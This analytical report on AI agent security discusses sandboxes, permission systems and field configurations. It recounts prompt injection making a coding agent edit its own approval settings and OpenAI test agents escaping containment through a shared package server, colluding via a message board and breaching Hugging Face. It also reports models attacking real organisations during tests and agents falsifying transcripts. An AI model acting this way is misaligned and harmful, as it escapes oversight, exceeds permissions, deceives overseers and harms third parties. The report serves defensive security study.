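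The coding agent Amp kept its list of pre-approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. Planted text led the agent to change the file, and unauthorised code then ran on the developer's machine. The change took effect in Amp, whereas Li and colleagues' test of other coding agents did not establish whether such a change would.

The counts depend a good deal on judgement. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval prompts, which looks like a human weak link, but the paper doesn't count it as one in either the table or the text. The paper's definition of the human weak link includes policies that an administrator makes too permissive, so the mistaken exemption in Claude Code's approval rules could count too. Secure information flow is also so broad that almost any successful injection would violate it.

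The researchers who sorted the attacks were also arguing that agent security is a systems problem, and the paper describes no independent check of their sorting. Ten of the eleven cases come from Embrace the Red, Johann Rehberger's blog, which the paper lists as an author affiliation. His interests may therefore have influenced which kinds of failure appear.

The paper argues that the principles could have prevented these attacks if developers had applied them, though applying them would have been much easier in some cases than in others. Amp's developers could have made the settings file read-only for the agent. For Operator, the paper recommends sandboxing or information flow control and rejects asking the user to confirm every page visit. However, it says that building a sandboxing or information flow control mechanism for these models is an open problem. The eleven cases are good evidence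 that structural faults accompany successful attacks, but weaker evidence that known methods could have removed all of them.

### The package server at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts, both published in August, are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

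OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Each agent worked in its own container without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server inside the research environment.

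That server undermined both network isolation and the separation between runs. It could contact outside addresses, so an agent that got it to make a request could reach the internet through it. It also stored what agents wrote to it, and agents in other containers could read that data. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared component defeated two controls that looked independent.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the server's software, some of them previously unknown. They did not need to exploit a flaw to leave each other messages. METR found that the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough, and understood that the software was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Patches can fix flaws, but stopping the messages required a structural change, such as giving each run its own store.

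About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to pass their evaluation tasks, some of which were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

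*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to three failures:

- The network restrictions covered direct connections but not requests that the server made for an agent, so mediation was incomplete.
- The server's shared storage let information pass between runs that should have been separate.
- Permission to fetch packages gave agents much wider access to the internet than they needed, which violated least privilege.

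Tamper resistance failed too, because agents gained administrator rights over the server, which was part of the boundary. The server was also a large, general-purpose product, so nobody could have verified it as completely as Anderson's third condition requires.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

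| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Investigation of a server outage revealed an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter access, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
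| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, by the next day, had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The responders in June recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. The monitoring tools had detected some of the activity, and a stronger sandbox would not have corrected the decision to let the run continue.

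OpenAI has since removed the package server from the research environment. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. These workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some workflows need. OpenAI also says it is preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

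OpenAI is extending its use of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. It says the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim is made in hindsight, and the June alert didn't prevent the breach two weeks later. A new rule on responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The technical report doesn't give results from testing the new design against the models that escaped.

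### Tests with the internet connected

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident that did not require a sandbox to fail. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI deliberately included internet access in this test and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

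Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI detected it on 28 July from unusual data transfers out of its systems, then ended the tests.

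Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. Few incident reports give enough information to calculate such a rate. The 8.2% figure applies to two cyber challenges with safeguards off, and agents doing office work under normal safeguards could have a very different rate.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to review its own past cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found six in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

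Anthropic had intended these tests to run without an internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, so a model may have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise.

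Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. This gap doesn't show that Anthropic's test was safer, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which access was possible, and Claude may never have had or used a connection in most of them. AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose.

### A breached boundary and an overly broad permission

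These incidents had similar outcomes but would need different repairs.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | Open | None |
| Actual internet access | Through flaws in a shared service | Open | Open by mistake |
| Result | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 19 unsanctioned actions, none successful | Models accessed the systems of three organisations |
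| Most direct repair | Close the indirect routes | Limit what agents may do online | Check the connection before each test |

OpenAI's agents crossed a boundary. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but that permission was broader than the institute intended. A perfect sandbox with the same open connection would have allowed all 19 actions. In Anthropic's case, simply trying to connect from inside the environment could have revealed the mistake before any model ran.

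The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also distinguishes between a sandbox, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and a limit on authority, which controls what the agent may do there. In one of its examples, developers restricted which part of a gym's booking service an agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. Although the restriction worked, the agent could still interfere with a stranger's booking.

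A limit on authority is harder to write for an open-ended cyber test. AISI wanted its agents to use the internet, and a request that reads a public page can look much like one that probes a company's server. A list of approved targets would be easy to enforce but would exclude most of the internet. A rule against attacking anyone outside the test would match what AISI wanted, but it would leave the semantic gap, because a program would still have to decide which requests count as an attack.

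Both kinds of failure occurred at OpenAI. The agents built their message board with access that OpenAI had given them, but exploited flaws to reach the internet. They then used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally published, which gave them access they were not authorized to have.

### Reduced safeguards and self-reporting

All three organisations were testing cyber abilities with some safeguards off, so the incidents show little about how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the runtime and standing instructions from OpenAI's products reduced this behaviour more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. These measures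 depend on models' good judgement, so the results do not show whether the products' sandboxes would have contained the same agents.

Nobody knows how many comparable systems had controls that held. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most a few percent, but the exact total is secret. Successful controls appear in the record mainly by accident. For example, OpenAI's timeline lists three early failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, but the public learned of them only because a later attempt succeeded.

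The organisations involved also supplied most of the evidence. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, but their remit excluded the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that every important redaction is noted in the report. METR acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions out of concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

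Because it had so much material, METR gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in their work and could not rule out deliberate deception. It also estimated that agents in the incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the command recorded was not the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator who has only the agent's transcript cannot be sure what the agent did.

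The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for fuller investigations that would include assessing whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes of an incident. METR's own investigation of OpenAI did not assess this.

### Whether any boundary can hold a capable model

Some critics conclude from these incidents that a capable enough model will find a way out of any system meant to contain it. The events of early July support this view. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of its package server. It blocked the known flaws, removed the shared credential and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox.

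Ordinary virtual machines have also failed outside OpenAI. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who suspected that GPT-5.6-Cyber would break out of one, and who said that how often and how it succeeded "removed all doubt". The tester blames the amount of code exposed to the agent, since even a harmless-seeming feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack. If models get better at finding flaws faster than engineers remove them, a boundary that holds this year may fail next year even if its code hasn't changed.

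The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes a problem that would remain even if every sandbox worked. He notes that OpenAI's agents changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store. Personal agents could do the same through email, chat or shared documents, and a malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Blocking those channels would make the agents much less useful.

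*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the boundary at OpenAI was incomplete, so its failure does not show that containment cannot work. The escape supports this, because the network controls blocked an agent in control of its virtual machine when it tried to connect to the internet directly. It got out through the package server, which those controls did not cover. A reviewer could have learned before the tests that the server had outside access and that separate runs could write to it. Giving each run a private set of packages, on a server with no outside connection, would have removed both kinds of access even if the software had the same flaws.

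The reply is less convincing as a general rule, because after any escape an investigator can find a missing check and call the boundary incomplete. The claim is testable only if the designers state, before any escape, which routes exist and why each is closed. The paper also acknowledges that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI's new design still includes a cached internet service, so it too relies on software between agents and the outside world.

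Critics and designers would both expect agents to escape from the system OpenAI had in July. They disagree about a much smaller system with no shared services and no indirect way out, and none of these incidents tested one. A fair test would have independent reviewers approve such a design in advance, then give capable agents a large budget to attack it. An escape through a route the reviewers had declared closed would support the critics. If every agent failed, the result would support the designers' claim for those models and that budget, but a stronger model could still escape.

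## How agents are configured in the field

OpenClaw comes with a sandbox that is off by default. To find out how many owners turn it on, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for copies of OpenClaw's settings file on 27 April 2026. The search found 104 files in 88 projects, and 82 of them could be analysed.

Each file was checked for three controls. Gateway authentication requires anyone who contacts the agent to prove who they are. Execution restrictions limit the commands the agent can run, and sandboxing confines its tools to a container.

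| Kind of file | Files | Gateway authentication | Execution restrictions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of settings that someone had used | 36 | 29 (81%) | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0 | 0 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 | 0 |
| All readable files, including other templates | 82 | 51 (62%) | 3 | 0 |

None of the 36 backups had a sandbox, but even if they were a random sample of OpenClaw users, up to 9.7% of all users could have one. For the 14 active deployments, the upper limit would be about 23%. The sample isn't random, though, because the files come from people who put their settings on a public website, and more careful owners may keep theirs private. OpenClaw's developers counted more than 40,000 active copies that month, so the backups represent fewer than one in 1,000.

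A settings file also would not show whether an owner runs all of OpenClaw inside a virtual machine or uses NemoClaw. The scan may also have missed some sandboxes, because it checked only one setting and Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw accepts permission settings at several levels. Even so, 29 of the 36 backups had authentication and none had either of the other controls. That pattern is hard to explain by supposing that careful owners kept their files private, because the owners who set up authentication left out the other controls.

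### Controlling who may call an agent

Suppose the owner of the email assistant enters a password and asks what day the plumber is coming. The password check ends before the assistant opens the stranger's email, so the check cannot limit what the assistant does next.

Authentication is still useful because it stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly. NVIDIA's testers found that the agents they attacked were open to too many people. In Zhang and colleagues' scan, 12 of the 14 active deployments had no gateway authentication. A scan of internet addresses could count the agents that accept requests from strangers, but it could not show whether their tools run in a sandbox.

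Many owners start from a template that someone else wrote. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 templates from two collections for the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and found that 216 (55%) had no security instructions. The others had instructions such as never to log a password, but a security instruction in a template is only text in the model's context. The collections contained no settings files, so a user who copies a template keeps OpenClaw's default settings.

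Turning a control on did not always work either. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's approval system. One owner was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and relaxed the settings. In another complaint, a user reported that choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command also approved the shell that ran it, which let the agent run any other command without asking.

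### How products ask for permission

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial products. They were interested in rules that individual users can set, because the right rule often depends on the person. For example, a developer might allow an agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would stop one user from booking with a specialist travel agency, and it would be too loose for another user who never wants to share passport details.

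Most of the 21 proposals aim for at least one of three things. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting rules, eleven write the rules in a precise formal language, and twelve leave enforcement to ordinary code or to the user's decision. None achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although most of the commercial products allow this.

Michael and Roesner tried the products in late May and early June 2026.

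| Product | How users control actions | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | A model sometimes approved actions marked "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts, including for access to folders | Old sessions kept their folder access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covers | Users could not approve actions in advance |
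| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | Users could neither approve nor deny actions there |
| Codex | Prompts, or optional review by a model | The review applied to every tool in a session or to none |

Complete mediation also failed in ChatGPT. The agent needed permission to open the user's Gmail account in chat mode, but in agent mode it could open Gmail through the remote browser without asking.

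The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had selected "Needs approval". An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would expect a prompt. Blocking the tool was the only way to prevent these automatic approvals.

Products also enforce permissions in different places. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default. Approval prompts are part of the agent's own application. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before running it, but cannot monitor or control what the command does after that. If the command starts another program, the operating system's restrictions still apply to that program, but the application's do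 not. Lists of forbidden commands have this weakness and others. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the method.

The five products come from only two companies. Their code is secret, so Michael and Roesner could observe what users experience but not how the products enforce their rules. Their evidence that the prompt was missing is fairly good, because the browser recorded that the tool call required no approval. Claude's explanation, that it had inferred permission from the request, is much weaker evidence of why the prompt was missing.

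### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object to some kinds of request.

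Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

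The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Some of the decline could also be a selection effect, since people who approve quickly see more prompts and are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace prompts with the automatic mode. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't easily explain the large difference between 13.6% and 89%.

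The automatic mode did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority during employees' work, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

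People also avoid prompts by changing their settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because the agent can write the program itself. Together, these two groups make up 48% of active users if the percentages refer to all active users, or about 24% if they refer only to those who have written rules.

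Cursor also reports in *Agent Sandboxing* that users' lists of approved commands often gave the agent more power than intended. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's own users allowed every command that starts Python. One user had permanently approved a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

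Even an attentive user can miss an attack. IBM's testers showed that a bug report can contain text its reader never sees, and a user can also be tricked into giving the harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for flagging the transfer, because the user requested it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the transfer.

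### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because the agent can work freely inside it and has to ask only when it needs something outside. Three developers have published figures:

| Developer | Effect of the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code |
| Cursor | Agents stop 40% less often |
| OpenAI | 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval |

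The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the sandboxes. OpenAI's are an illustrative snapshot of internal use, and Trębacz and colleagues say the ratios depend on the work and the settings. In that snapshot, a model reviewed the other 720 actions and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

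Fewer prompts might make people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the improvement would be limited, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The stronger argument for a sandbox is that it blocks some actions whether or not anyone is paying attention.

Adoption is harder to measure. Haugland (February 2026) reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that, after a three-month rollout, a third of requests to Cursor on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. That is far above the zero in the OpenClaw files, but Cursor rolled out the sandbox itself, whereas OpenClaw owners had to find the setting.

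A count of sandboxes would also include some that leak data. Claude Cowork restricted the addresses its agent could contact, but it had to allow Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, which the network filter allowed because the destination was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a component that accepts only the session's own credentials. A survey of settings would have recorded the network control as on both before and after the fix.

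### What developers disclose

Gaps in public information make it harder to compare the safety of agents before installing one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each agent, including eight on safety. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), and only four of the agents had public safety evaluations specific to the agent.

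Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may use a sandbox without describing it, so a blank field doesn't mean that a control is missing. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index therefore shows how little a customer can check in advance, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents are well built.

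Ratings on the AI Agent Index website suggest that human oversight weakens once companies deploy agents. The website rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the agent's work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Enterprise agents are at level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once it has deployed them.

### Published guidance and actual practice

The guidance largely agrees on what a builder should do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote with three other AWS specialists. Their most important recommendation is to refuse every tool call that no rule permits. They also want an agent to retrieve only the records its user could open through the normal application,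 so that an employee could not use the company's agent to read everyone's salaries. "The model is never the control," they write. The underlying reason, which David C gives in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to arbitrary addresses, blocking file writes outside the project folder, and preventing the agent from changing its configuration files. It does not want users to be able to approve exceptions to the last one. Some of this advice can be compared with the available field data, but none of that data measures compliance exactly.

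| Advice | Closest field data |
|---|---|
| Have the operating system limit file writes and network connections (NVIDIA) | No sandbox in 82 OpenClaw files; a third of requests on Cursor's supported platforms |
| Refuse any tool call that no rule permits (SANS and AWS) | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed |
| Ask again for each exception to the sandbox (NVIDIA) | 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands |
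| Send high-impact actions to a person (SANS and AWS) | Paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |

The last row is a problem for the guidance as well as for users because it casts doubt on how reliable the person at the checkpoint is. The guidance may work better than 13.6% suggests if approval requests are rare and explain what is at stake. Users' willingness to reject plans offers some support for this, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

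Organisations can also take some of these choices away from individuals. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside the sandbox. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The owner of a personal OpenClaw agent has no administrator to set such rules, so the default settings matter more.

### Why incident surveys cannot show the cause

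Companies that sell security products often publish surveys of AI incidents, but these surveys can misstate how much a good architecture helps because respondents can report only the incidents they notice. Suppose that in one year 10% of companies with good logs have an incident and 80% of those notice it, while 20% of companies with poor logs have an incident and 20% of those notice it. In a survey, 8% of the first group and 4% of the second would report an incident. Good logging would appear to double the risk, although companies with good logs had incidents at half the rate.

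The companies also differ in other ways. Help Net Security cites an IBM finding that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without the company's oversight. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also not know where its data is or who can access it, and either could make a breach more expensive even if no AI was involved. Timing can also mislead, because if companies buy a sandbox after an incident, a survey will find more past incidents among those that have one.

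Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes a report in which sandboxing cut "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6. Residual risk is a score, not a count of successful attacks, so if the scoring gives credit for a sandbox, some of the reduction is true by definition. The report's more useful finding is that two builds of the same platform could differ more in their scores than entire classes of agent, so a customer may approve one build and end up running another.

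Even detailed records from a single product can have these problems. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions the system did not flag.

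A developer could get better evidence about a new control while introducing it. Haugland says that Cursor released its sandbox gradually. If a company first gave a sandbox to a random half of its users and checked both halves for harmful actions in the same way, the groups would differ only in the sandbox and by chance. Cursor's published result compares how often agents stopped, not how much harm they did.
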